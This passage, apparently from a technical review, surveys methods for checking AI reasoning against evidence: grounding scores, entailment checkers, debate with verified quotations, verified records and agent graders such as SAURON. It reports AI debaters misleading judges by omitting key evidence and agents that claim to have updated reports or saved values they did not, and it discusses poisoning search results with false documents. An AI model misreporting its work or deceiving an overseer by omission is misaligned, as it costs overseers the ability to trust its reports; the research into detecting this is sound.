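Shin tested EGSR with adversarial passages added to the evidence set. The average grounding score fell from 0.343 to 0.324, a drop of about 5.5%, which met the criterion Shin had set in advance of keeping at least 90% of the usual score. Accuracy barely changed, at 48.2% without the added passages and 48.3% with them. Shin does not explain how the adversarial passages were made, how many there were or whether they were believable. If they were easy to dismiss, we learn little from the small drop about how EGSR would cope with a convincing false document.

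The grounding score is also poorly suited to this test. For each atomic claim, it uses only the passage that best supports the claim. Suppose the evidence on Riverton includes a fabricated survey in which 70% of the new journeys replaced driving. The Reasoner might then write that most of the new passengers had given up driving. The fabricated survey entails this sentence, so the sentence can score as highly as a true one even though the genuine survey contradicts it.

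For a fixed piece of reasoning, adding passages can never lower this kind of score. If *s*(*c*, *e*) is the support that passage *e* gives to claim *c*, and *F* is the set of added passages, then

max over *E* ∪ *F* of *s*(*c*, *e*) ≥ max over *E* of *s*(*c*, *e*),

because the larger set still contains the old best match. If Shin scored the reasoning against the enlarged set, the drop to 0.324 must have come from changes in what the system wrote. It can't show how many claims relied on false passages. Scoring against the original passages alone would be more informative, since a claim taken from a false passage would then usually lose its support. A direct count of the claims that depend on added passages would be better still.

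People may also plant false documents where a search is likely to find them, which researchers call poisoning. As the bixonimania case showed, checking claims against documents doesn't help when the documents themselves are false, so a system has to assess its sources separately. It can limit which collections it searches, record where each passage came from, and require a second source for the most important claims.

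The second source has to be independent of the first. Five news sites that copy the same press release are only one piece of evidence. Tool-MAD's two debaters can have the same problem. If the web debater finds a page that copied its facts from Wikipedia, the two will agree even though they have only one source between them.

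## Checking an answer and deciding what passes

Suppose a Checker compares the sentence "the drug cut the risk by about half" with the trial's stroke rates and gives it a support score of 0.3 out of 1. The Gate then decides what happens to the sentence. It could delete the sentence, send it back to the Reasoner, or let it through because the threshold is 0.25. A bad result can therefore come from an inaccurate score from the Checker or a poor rule in the Gate.

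### Exact comparison

The simplest Checker is ordinary software that searches a document for a quotation or compares a number with a stored value, then returns "match" or "no match". It uses very little compute and always gives the same result for the same input. However, it can only confirm that the quoted words are in the source, not that they support the Reasoner's conclusion.

This kind of check can fail on numbers, because a passage can support a number that it never mentions. For example, rates of 60 and 40 per 1,000 entail a reduction of one third, but a program that searches for "one third" will not find it. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a fact-checking system that their company sells. One of its rules compares numbers. In a test with 22,832 supported and 6,488 unsupported claims, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Each figure is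 slightly under 0.5% of its group, so the rule was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one.

### Debates with verified quotations

Exact comparison also made possible a different kind of debate, in which the judge can't read the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built on experiments from 2023. They had two models read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. Software searched the story for each quotation in their arguments and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

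With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% with debate, compared with 48% when a judge saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges reached 88% with debate and 60% without it. Much of the benefit came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell because debaters could lie more easily. Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments.

But an accurate quotation can still mislead. In another set-up, a single adviser argued for an answer that was sometimes wrong. In 74% of the human judges' mistakes in this set-up, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers often quoted the story accurately but left out the passages that disproved their case. Checking that quotations match the story can't reveal such omissions, but a Checker that can search the whole story might. In the two-sided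 debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of the human judges' mistakes.

Some model judges also accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions. Having the Gate delete these quotations before they reach the judge would be safer. A follow-up, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), kept the marks and the warning instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the approach to factual claims, with debaters who highlight evidence and cite web addresses. The judge there is prompted to consider how credible the sources are, which an exact match cannot show.

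### Judging whether a passage supports a claim

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim, and typically returns probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It is trained on pairs of texts that people or other models have labelled. It is usually small and needs little compute, but its output includes no explanation.

A general language model can do the same job if a developer gives it the two texts and asks whether one supports the other. It can also identify the unsupported words, which a score alone doesn't do. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a source document and its summary, then returned a short reason and the first unsupported phrase, copied exactly, or "none". For the Drug X draft, the phrase might be "by about half". The Gate could then remove or correct those words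 and keep the rest of the sentence.

| Check | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Quotation or value, and the source | Match or no match | Does not test meaning |
| Entailment classifier | Passage and claim | Probabilities | Gives no reasons, and often does badly when the claim needs a calculation |
| Language model | Passage, claim and instructions | Verdict, reason and unsupported phrase | Costs more, and the reason can contradict the verdict |

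A check that takes less compute can work as well as one that takes more. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) compared a classifier with a prompted model on 56 pairs of claims and evidence. Each agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, so the final system used the classifier, which saved a model call. With so few pairs, though, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so one could still be substantially more accurate than the other.

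### Where these checks fail

Checking models can have trouble with even simple calculations. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a document that puts the boiling point of water at 212°F and a claim that puts it at 100°C. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checking model, rejected the claim. A much smaller model that writes out its reasoning accepted it, but it first stated that 100°C equals 100°F before giving the correct conversion. A Checker can therefore reach the right verdict through a false step, just as a Reasoner can.

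When a claim contains a negation, a Checker's verdict can contradict its own reasoning. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The open model Qwen 3.5 9B found the sentence that contradicts this claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". Across ten models given the same evidence, the researchers found 27 replies in which the verdict conflicted with the model's own assessment of the passages. The assessment was right in 19. Software could work out the verdict from the passage assessments instead of asking the model for it separately.

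Scope errors occur when a claim uses the source's words but goes further than the source. One document that Rao and Callison-Burch examined discussed the conservation of energy, while the claim added the conservation of mass and chemical equilibrium. A Checker that relies on shared words may accept such a claim. In their tests of a small, one-billion-parameter model, scope errors were the most common type of error on general claims. On scientific claims, the model was more often too cautious, which accounted for 41% of its errors. It rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not include the number of genomes. Larger models may make these mistakes in different proportions.

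Claims that need several passages often fail because the Checker is given only some of them. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 claims that did not follow from the premises cited for them, and found that 191 (83%) did follow from the full set of premises in each problem. The Gate should therefore have the Checker retry a claim with the whole evidence set before rejecting it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found a similar problem with climate claims, which typically need two to five Wikipedia passages. About 30% of the sampled errors involved confusion between "refuted" and "not enough information".

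### How accurate the best Checkers are

The standard comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. About 78% of its 29,320 test claims are supported, so a Checker that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected).

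Accepting everything scores only 50% on this measure. The benchmark calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the 11 results.

GauntletScore reached 79.51% in November 2026, compared with 79.45% for the best published system, nimble-v4-max. This difference is too small to matter, since GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%. Progress has been slow, as the open model Qwen3-32B already scored 77.6% in *HalluGuard*.

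GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts and puts questions about them to up to three commercial models, which Hobbs and Hinson call Readers A, B and C. Their results on a sample of 2,992 claims show how much a single score can hide:

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
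| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Readers A and C have almost the same balanced accuracy. A accepts about a third of unsupported claims, while C accepts about a fifth but rejects twice as many supported claims as A.

The benchmark also contains few of the claims that Checkers find hardest. Most of the examples whose reasoning Rao and Callison-Burch analysed needed little more than finding the matching text in the document. Checking long claims in parts seems to help. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries of full news articles, while Reader A caught 21. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that Reader A got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

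### From a report to a decision

The Gate needs an action for each possible report. It can keep a supported claim, qualify one that slightly overstates the evidence, and remove one that the evidence contradicts. If the passages don't cover a claim, the Gate can trigger another search, and if that fails, the system can decline to answer.

SAGE (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about ancient Chinese documents, separates checking an answer from deciding what to do next. One model, the Checker, labels each atomic claim as supported, contradicted, insufficiently supported or not applicable. A fixed rule then uses the Checker's report to determine whether the system stops, gathers more evidence or abstains. When the rule triggered another round on knowledge questions, the share of supported claims rose from 69% to 74%. The Checker produced both figures, so they don't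 show whether people would find the answers better supported.

In the main description of SAGE, the system abstains when its budget for further rounds runs out, but in the appendix it returns the best-supported answer so far. A reader given that answer would need to know that it had not passed the check.

A strict Gate can also throw away correct verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues added rules that changed a verdict to "not enough information" if, for example, the Checker had not marked any passage as supporting it. In a test on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and nine from one wrong verdict to another. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the number of right verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

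One rule caused most of the damage, blocking ten verdicts, seven of which were right. Under this rule, words such as "said" or "declared" triggered a second review of whether the evidence established who had said what. The rule also applied to a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, because it treated "states" as a verb.

The same rules can help one Checker and harm another. In the test with ten models, which left out the rule about reported speech, the net effect ranged from four more correct verdicts to 15 fewer. The model with 15 fewer often gave a low figure for how much of the claim its evidence covered, even when its verdict was correct. Developers should therefore retest a Gate whenever they change the Checker.

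### How errors add up

Suppose a Checker passes 90% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. Such a Checker would be better than any in the table above. If a draft contains eight supported claims and two unsupported ones, an average of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 supported claims and 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 unsupported claims will pass. That means 7.2/7.5, or 96%, of the claims that pass are supported.

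That percentage depends heavily on the draft. If only two of the ten claims were supported, 1.8 supported and 1.2 unsupported claims would pass, so only 60% of the remaining claims would be supported. With Reader A's error rates, about 92% of the claims remaining from the original draft would be supported.

Removing individual claims works for a list of separate facts, but in a chain of reasoning each step may depend on the one before. The Gate may then require every claim to pass, which means that the lowest score must be at least the threshold *τ*:

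min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *τ*.

The formal version of EGSR decides when to stop by checking the lowest claim score against a threshold. Averaging the scores instead can hide a serious error. For example, if nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the average is 0.865, which passes a threshold of 0.8 even though the lowest score fails.

As with finely split claims, the stricter rule rejects a lot of good reasoning. If the Checker accepts 90% of supported claims, a chain of ten supported claims passes in full only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. For nine out of ten such chains to pass, the Checker would have to accept about 99% of supported claims. But the draft with two unsupported claims would pass in full only about 1% of the time. The rule therefore makes sense when one false step could do serious harm and a person can review what the Gate rejects.

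Allowing retries reduces the number of sound claims that the Gate rejects. With three tries, a supported claim passes 99.9% of the time. But an unsupported claim also gets more chances, and the probability that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.85³ = 39%.

If every claim in the original draft had three tries, about 8.0 supported and 0.8 unsupported claims would pass, and the share of passing claims that are supported would fall from 96% to 91%. A retry should therefore require new evidence or a real change to the claim.

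A second Checker can make the Gate stricter or more lenient. If two independent Checkers must both approve a claim, 81% of supported claims and 2% of unsupported ones pass. If the Gate rejects a claim only when both object, 99% of supported claims and 28% of unsupported ones pass. GauntletScore applies the second rule to contradictions, counting them only when two readers agree. Hobbs and Hinson argue that false alarms waste experts' time and lead them to ignore the system.

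### When errors are not independent

A Checker that misreads a claim once will often misread it again. If its errors are perfectly linked, it either gets the whole group of claims or attempts right or gets the whole group wrong:

| Event | Independent errors | Perfectly linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten supported claims all pass | 35% | 90% |
| Two unsupported claims both pass | 2% | 15% |
| A supported claim passes within three tries | 99.9% | 90% |
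| An unsupported claim passes within three tries | 39% | 15% |

Real Checkers fall somewhere in between. The averages of 7.2 and 0.3 are the same in both cases, but linked errors make very good and very bad results more common. Linked errors also make retries less dangerous and less useful, because the Checker mostly repeats its first decision.

Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model identical requests twice. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, the verdict changed for 20 of 293 claims, or about 7%. A simple retry would therefore leave most errors uncorrected. If the Reasoner rewrites the claim each time, it may gradually find wording that the Checker accepts, and an unsupported claim could then pass more than 39% of the time.

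Errors are not independent across different models either. Of the 215 claims labelled true or false in the ten-model test, at least seven models gave a final verdict of "not enough information" on 26. If the models had abstained independently at their actual rates, we would expect fewer than one such claim. All ten gave a definite verdict on 76 claims, compared with about 16 expected. Some of this clustering may be justified, because the evidence for certain claims may have been insufficient. But the clustering makes agreement among ten models much weaker evidence than ten independent checks would be.

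### Correcting one step at a time

Instead of checking a finished draft, a system can check each step before the Reasoner builds on it. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, do this for questions that need several facts. (An unrelated tool from 2024, also called SAFE, rates the factual accuracy of long answers.) The Reasoner writes one step at a time, and each step must express a single relation, such as who directed a film. A separate Checker reads the question, ten passages and the steps so far. It either accepts the new step or returns three things:

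- the type of error, such as an unsupported fact, a faulty inference or a repeated step;
- a diagnosis of what went wrong;
- guidance on what to write instead.

The Reasoner then revises the step. The system allows up to three retries and ten steps.

One question asked which of two films had the director who died earlier. The Reasoner began with the date of Chester Withey's death, which was correct and came from a passage. When the model checked its own work, it accepted this step and eventually answered with Withey's name instead of a film. When SAFE's Checker reviewed the step instead, it objected that no step had yet connected Withey to either film. The Reasoner then added the connection and named the right film. An entailment check alone would have accepted the first step, because the passage supported it.

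Kwon and colleagues tested five open models on 1,000 questions from each of three collections:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80.8% | 85.5% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| Model checks itself | 78.6% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| SAFE | 90.8% | 90.3% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

For each model, SAFE's average accuracy was 4.9 to 11.1 percentage points higher than the better of the other two methods. Self-checking lowered the accuracy of four of the five models but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 66.6% to 74.3%. In smaller tests with stronger models, SAFE raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 86.7% to 90.0%.

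These gains are large, but they don't come from checking alone, because the Checker's guidance can contain the correct fact. When a Reasoner placed Lake Eden in New York, the Checker told it to write that the lake is in Alberta, Canada. With Llama, guidance alone gave 85.4% accuracy, the same as guidance with a diagnosis, while a diagnosis alone gave 77.9%. All five models finished between 84% and 86%, although they had started between 67% and 81%. We would expect these results if the Checker was supplying much of the reasoning. Its developers trained it on questions from the same three collections, and the comparison does not include a version in which the Checker answers the questions by itself.

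The Checker can also detect that a passage is missing. In another test, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the Checker to write a search query when the evidence was insufficient. Accuracy was 44.9% with the incomplete evidence and 85.8% after the search.

### Declining to answer

A system that may abstain needs two scores. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. It can raise its selective accuracy by answering only easy questions, so the two scores should be read together.

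Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system that can search the web, look up research papers and run code before labelling a claim confirmed, refuted or uncertain. The model itself, rather than a separate Gate, decides whether the evidence is good enough. The system answered 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage), and 87 of those answers were right (97.8% selective accuracy).

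The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and got 93 (97.9%) right. The other system also gave two wrong answers and left six claims unanswered. Abstaining brought no measurable benefit here, although 95 mostly easy claims are a poor test of it.

Yang also reports that the web-search system was better calibrated, meaning its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. Part of this difference comes from how abstentions are scored. One of the measures, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. It treats an abstention as a probability of 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total for each unanswered claim. The six abstentions add 0.016 to the average, and the two systems' scores differ by 0.017.

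A system can also abstain on most claims. Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST Agents*, tested two versions of a claim-checking system on short political statements. The basic version retrieves passages, compares each one with the claim and combines the results. It answered "uncertain" about 70% of the time. The extended version splits a claim into parts, has four verifiers with different instructions vote on each part, and then combines the parts by logical rules. One verifier prefers official sources, for example, and another looks for weak causal arguments. This version answered "uncertain" about 82% of the time.

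The combining rule may be one reason for the increase. If one part is true and another is uncertain, a claim that needs both remains uncertain, so each additional part is another chance for the whole claim to end up uncertain. Gaddam and colleagues mainly attribute the increase to the evidence, which came from Wikipedia and a limited set of news and government documents.

The vote is also flawed because it counts each verifier's stated confidence twice. A verifier's weight depends on the quality of the retrieved evidence, its stated confidence and whether it ran without an error. The system then multiplies this weight by the confidence. Since the verifiers assess the same evidence, their votes differ almost entirely because of their stated confidence. With an evidence score of 0.5, one verifier with a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.68 votes, more than the combined 0.60 of two verifiers with a confidence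 of 0.5.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the test allows only true or false, while the system can also answer "uncertain". Counting every "uncertain" as false, or every one as true, gives an accuracy between 48.5% and 52.0%, compared with 65.2% for BERT, an older language model trained directly on such statements. Gaddam and colleagues also report about 19% for the basic version without this conversion. If that figure counts every "uncertain" as an error, the system was right on roughly 63% of the statements it did answer, which is close to BERT's accuracy on the full test.

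## Carrying verified results into the next round

After the Gate has ruled on the draft about Drug X, the next round can start from the whole transcript, a summary or a verified record. The transcript is the simplest option and keeps every draft, question, passage and decision, but that includes the sentence "the drug cut the risk by about half", which the Reasoner may reuse. A summary is shorter, but it may leave out the participants' ages with no sign that they are missing. A verified record keeps only the claims that passed the Gate, each with a pointer to its source.

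Summaries matter most when the reasoning is long. *Dealog* (Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system whose agents write to a shared log. When the log approaches a limit of about 4,000 tokens, a model condenses the oldest entries into at most 300 tokens. Doubling the limit raised accuracy by an average of only 1.3 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy rose from 70% to 74% on CRT-QA, which involves long chains of reasoning about tables and had the most truncation under the original limit.

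### What a record contains

An entry needs a claim, the location of its source, a status and a list of the other entries it depends on. For Drug X, the record might look like this:

| No. | Claim | Source | Status | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who took the drug had 40 strokes per 1,000 | Passage on stroke rates | Supported | – |
| 2 | People who did not had 60 per 1,000 | Passage on stroke rates | Supported | – |
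| 3 | The rate with the drug was one third lower | Calculation | Supported | 1, 2 |
| 4 | All participants were between 50 and 70 | Passage on participants | Supported | – |
| 5 | The trial report gives no separate figure for people over 60 | Whole report | Supported | – |

The system can add, qualify or withdraw entries. Before the system adds an entry, the Checker compares the claim with its source or, for a calculation, with the entries used in it. Qualifying an entry narrows its claim, for example by adding "among adults between 50 and 70" to entry 3. Withdrawing an entry takes it out of use.

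Withdrawal is the hardest of these to do properly. Suppose the researchers who ran the trial correct the rate without the drug from 60 to 50. The system withdraws entry 2 and adds the new figure, but entry 3 still lists the reduction as one third, when it is now one fifth. The system therefore has to recheck every entry that depends on the withdrawn one, directly or through other entries. Jon Doyle described software for tracking such dependencies in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system.

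Chakraborty and colleagues tested how often withdrawing a log entry changes an answer. They took 100 correct answers from each of three datasets, deleted the one log entry each answer cited, and had the model answer again from the rest of the log. The answer changed in 60 to 70 cases per dataset. In 81% of the cases where it did not change, a second entry contained the same fact. A record should therefore list alternative sources for a claim, so that the claim is kept if one source is withdrawn but another still supports it.

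The system should also keep withdrawn entries in a separate log, with the reasons, so that a later round does not add them again.

### Accepting one statement at a time

Cumulative Reasoning, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method for carrying a language model's verified results into the next round of reasoning. A proposer suggests a new statement, and a verifier judges whether it follows from the premises and the statements accepted so far. The method adds only accepted statements to the context for the next proposal. A reporter decides when the accepted statements are enough to answer the question.

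Suppose a puzzle states that every nurse at a clinic works nights and that nobody who works nights parks outside. The proposer might suggest that no nurse parks outside. The verifier accepts this, and later steps can use it without deriving it again. If the proposer suggests that no doctor parks outside, the verifier should reject the statement, which keeps it out of the context.

This works well for puzzles, which state all their premises. For a question about Drug X, the verifier would also need to check the premises against the trial's report.

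### SAURON's procedure

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a system that checks each statement against a source. It grades the work of AI agents on jobs such as auditing someone's subscriptions. Its two main sources are the trace, which is a log of everything the agent did and saw, and the final state, which is the files and stored values the agent left behind.

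In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent said it had updated the report. SAURON had to judge the agent's work against 30 criteria, including whether the Amazon total in the report matched the account data.

A small model first groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence and writes a short briefing on the task. The briefing suggests where to look but can't count as evidence. For each group, SAURON then follows these steps:

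1. An investigator searches the trace and the final state, a small portion at a time.
2. It proposes a claim with an evidence type and a location. For example, the claim that the savings goal is $20,000 has the type "state value" and points to the place where that value is stored.
3. The system retrieves the content at that location. If it can't, it rejects the claim.
4. Software checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. Other claims go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the cited content.
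5. The system stores the result. A rejected claim goes back to the investigator with a reason, and any revised version becomes a new entry.
6. The investigator proposes a verdict on a criterion and cites entries. A finalizer accepts the verdict only if verified entries support it.

In the example, the investigator found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. Both figures passed the check, so the finalizer could accept the verdict that the agent had not met this criterion. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the verified claims and their locations.

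The model call in step 4 acts as a Checker that isn't given the Reasoner's draft. It must reject any claim that adds a cause or generalisation missing from the source. In the Drug X draft, it should reject "the result holds for people over 60" if the investigator cites only the passage on participants.

SAURON has to decide every criterion. If the investigator runs out of time or searches, SAURON marks the remaining criteria as unmet but notes that evidence was missing, so a reader can tell a failed search from a failure by the agent.

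### SAURON's results

The first benchmark had 100 tasks with 2,586 criteria, which people had labelled as met or unmet. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 in detecting unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest other system. SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria (2.5%) and Gandalf on 121. This is a very good result for SAURON, because two human annotators had disagreed with each other on 5% of the criteria before a senior annotator settled the differences.

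However, Gandalf could not read the trace in this comparison. SAURON led by 0.07 on criteria about the agent's actions and by 0.03 on criteria about the outcome, so some of its advantage probably came from having more evidence.

The second benchmark removes this difference in access. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of records, most of them by inserting a fault into one copy and leaving the other clean. In one type of fault, a tool reports that it has saved a value, but the value is missing from the final state. Some of the other systems also received the full trace:

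| System | Faults caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with full trace | 74% | 7% |

When the fault was a missing value, Gandalf flagged clean records slightly more often than faulty ones, even with the trace, while SAURON separated them perfectly. A system can have both sources and still not compare them. SAURON did worst when an action was moved to the wrong place in the sequence, where the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates was 69 percentage points.

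The third benchmark, TRAIL, contains real errors by other agents. On its larger part, 117 traces of general research tasks, SAURON located 73% of the annotated errors, compared with 55% for the best alternative. It correctly identified both the location and type of 44% of the errors, compared with 25%. On 31 software traces, it identified both for only 10%, compared with 6%. Reading whole traces made it about twice as expensive as the alternatives.

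### What the independent check adds

Sanayei and colleagues then removed parts of SAURON and tested each version on 860 decisions from the first two benchmarks:

| Version | F1 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| No access to the trace | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| No check of any claims | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| No check of claims that need interpretation | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Model checks exact claims too | 0.96 | 1.01 |

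The check improved F1 by 0.03 and raised the cost by about two thirds. Access to the trace improved F1 by 0.15. As in the experiments with different roles and documents, access to the right source made the biggest difference.

All of the check's measured benefit came from claims that need interpretation. Exact claims were rare in this test, and the model judged them well when it replaced the software, so exact comparison may still be useful elsewhere.

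The 0.03 measures the value of checking claims, not of the whole record, because the system without that check still required a location that it could retrieve, stored the entries and used the finalizer. Requiring a real location may prevent many unsupported claims by itself. Sanayei and colleagues also didn't test a checker that could read the investigator's reasoning, so it is unclear how much SAURON gains from hiding that reasoning.

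### A log that keeps every entry

Dealog, by contrast, records findings without having a Checker approve them first. Separate agents read tables, text and images, and each adds its findings to the log with their type and source. A summarising agent drafts an answer from the log, and a verifying agent then compares the answer with the entries. If the verifying agent finds a problem, the agents get one more round. Wrong entries stay in the log, and the method relies on correct ones to outweigh them.

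Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with a corrupted table. One agent read a city's population as 1,204,000, while another quoted a passage that gave the correct figure, 1,024,000. The first draft used the wrong number. The verifying agent detected the contradiction, and the second draft used the right one.

In another example, a chart showed revenue of $4.7 million, but the software that described the image reported $4.1 million. No other entry mentioned the revenue, and the verifying agent could read only text, so it approved the incorrect figure even though the record of sources was complete.

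To test this more widely, Chakraborty and colleagues corrupted 30% of the evidence. They changed numbers, swapped table rows and deleted items, or in one test replaced names and altered the meaning of passages. They also corrupted some log entries before other agents read them. Dealog's scores fell by very different amounts:

| Test | Clean evidence | 30% corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
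| MultiModalQA, numbers and rows | 78.0% | 73.0% | 6.4% |
| MultiModalQA, names and meaning | 78.0% | 67.4% | 13.6% |
| TAT-QA, numbers and rows | 74.8% | 62.8% | 16.0% |
| MultiModalQA development set, numbers and rows | 80.1% | 67.4% | 15.9% |

Dealog's headline comparison uses the first row, where three other systems with shared memory lost between 18% and 31%. On TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, the other systems lost 17% to 22%, so Dealog's advantage was much smaller.

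Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the advantage to Dealog's simple scheduler, which calls the agents in a fixed order without interpreting the log. When they added a model that read the log and chose the next agent, the loss in the first test rose from 6.4% to 15.8%. The comparison is fair because nothing else changed. But the unmodified system lost 15.9% on the development set, so the choice of questions affected the result as much as the scheduler did.

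Letting all agents read the whole log also helped. On the development set, the score fell by 12.7 points with this access and by 17.9 points without it.

The verifying agent contributed less than the population example suggests. With 30% corruption, it caught 31% of the faults and repaired almost none. When a repair failed, the system kept its earlier answer, which was right in 61% of these cases. Dealog's resilience therefore depends mostly on having a second, correct source in the log. If the only source is wrong, as with the revenue chart, keeping every entry doesn't help.

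### Going back to an earlier state

A system can also respond to a contradiction by undoing part of its work. In *ReAgent* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025), agents split a question into parts, retrieve evidence and check it for conflicts. A log stores earlier states of their knowledge. If one agent finds a contradiction in its own statements, it returns to a consistent earlier state. If the contradiction involves several agents, a supervisor can return all of them to an earlier point and discard every statement they have made since.

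The supervisor works out what to undo by looking for a minimal conflict set, a group of statements that can't all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. If the Drug X record contained both 60 and 50 strokes per 1,000 for the same group, those two entries would form such a set. However, the set doesn't show which number is wrong, so the system still has to compare the sources.

Discarding statements based on when they were added can also remove too much. Restoring the Drug X record to its state before entry 2 would also remove entries 4 and 5, although neither depends on the stroke rates. Following the dependencies would remove only entry 3. ReAgent is more selective when it searches again, because it repeats only the question whose evidence it discarded.

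One of the paper's example questions is which US state hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics and has a capital smaller than its largest city. ReAgent found two populations for Sacramento, 508,000 and 1.5 million, and discarded the larger one. The correction was sensible but couldn't have affected the answer, because Los Angeles has about 3.9 million people, more than either figure for Sacramento.

Zhao and colleagues tested ReAgent on HotpotQA with GPT-4o. The system gave exactly the right answer 63.0% of the time with both local and global backtracking, 59.7% with only local, 42.7% with only global and 38.1% with neither. The paper also reports 38.1% for GPT-4o on its own, and the two corresponding scores for DeepSeek-V3 match as well. If the version without backtracking was just the bare model, comparing the full system with it also includes the effects of retrieval and of splitting the question.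 Splitting the question into three parts rather than leaving it whole improved accuracy by 16.1 points with GPT-4o. The clearest evidence for backtracking is therefore the 3.3 points gained by adding global backtracking to local backtracking.

### False entries that later rounds trust

A record saves work because later rounds don't have to check its entries again, but this also makes a false entry more harmful. If 96% of the entries are correct and errors are independent, a conclusion that rests on five entries has a 82% chance that all five are correct. With ten entries, this falls to 66%. These figures assume that every step of the reasoning is valid.

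In *Co-Sight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), agents share a store of facts labelled as given, retrieved, derived or assumed, which could limit this problem. A later agent can see that "the reduction was one third" is a calculation and "the result holds for people over 60" is an assumption. When an intermediate result violates a known rule, such as one about units, the system removes that result and the steps that depend on it, but keeps the valid earlier steps.

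Co-Sight also has several agents solve the same problem, and it accepts an intermediate result as a verified premise if enough of them reach it. It then focuses its checks on the steps where they disagree. This saves effort, but the agents are copies of one model with different amounts of randomness, so they may make the same mistake.

If two agents are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no facts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 6% of the results they agree on are wrong, and the system would not check any of these.

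Co-Sight allows the threshold for agreement to be two agents in a group of any size, so conflicting results can both count as verified. With four agents, for example, two could calculate a reduction of one third and the other two a reduction of one half. The algorithm would then remove both results from its list of conflicts. Requiring more than half of the agents to agree would prevent this.

With two agents, Co-Sight scored 91.2% on a set of short factual questions in Chinese, compared with 82.6% for the basic system. The store of facts added 2.4 points and the verification procedure added 6.2. Each added the same amount with or without the other, which does not support the synergy that Zhang and colleagues describe. At least on these questions, verification worked no better when it had structured facts to draw on.

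### Keeping evidence instead of conclusions

*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) carries results from one claim to the next. After checking a claim, it stores the passages it found under the names of the people, places or things in the claim, with the search query and the time. When a later claim mentions one of those names, the system retrieves the most relevant stored sentences before starting a new search.

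Because the memory stores passages rather than verdicts, the system judges each new claim afresh. Suppose it misread the Drug X report and accepted that the drug halved the risk. When a later claim mentioned Drug X, the system would retrieve the passage with the rates of 40 and 60 and have another chance to read it correctly. However, it would also keep retrieving a passage that was false. The time stamp helps with facts that change, such as who holds a public office, but only if the system uses it to decide when to search again.

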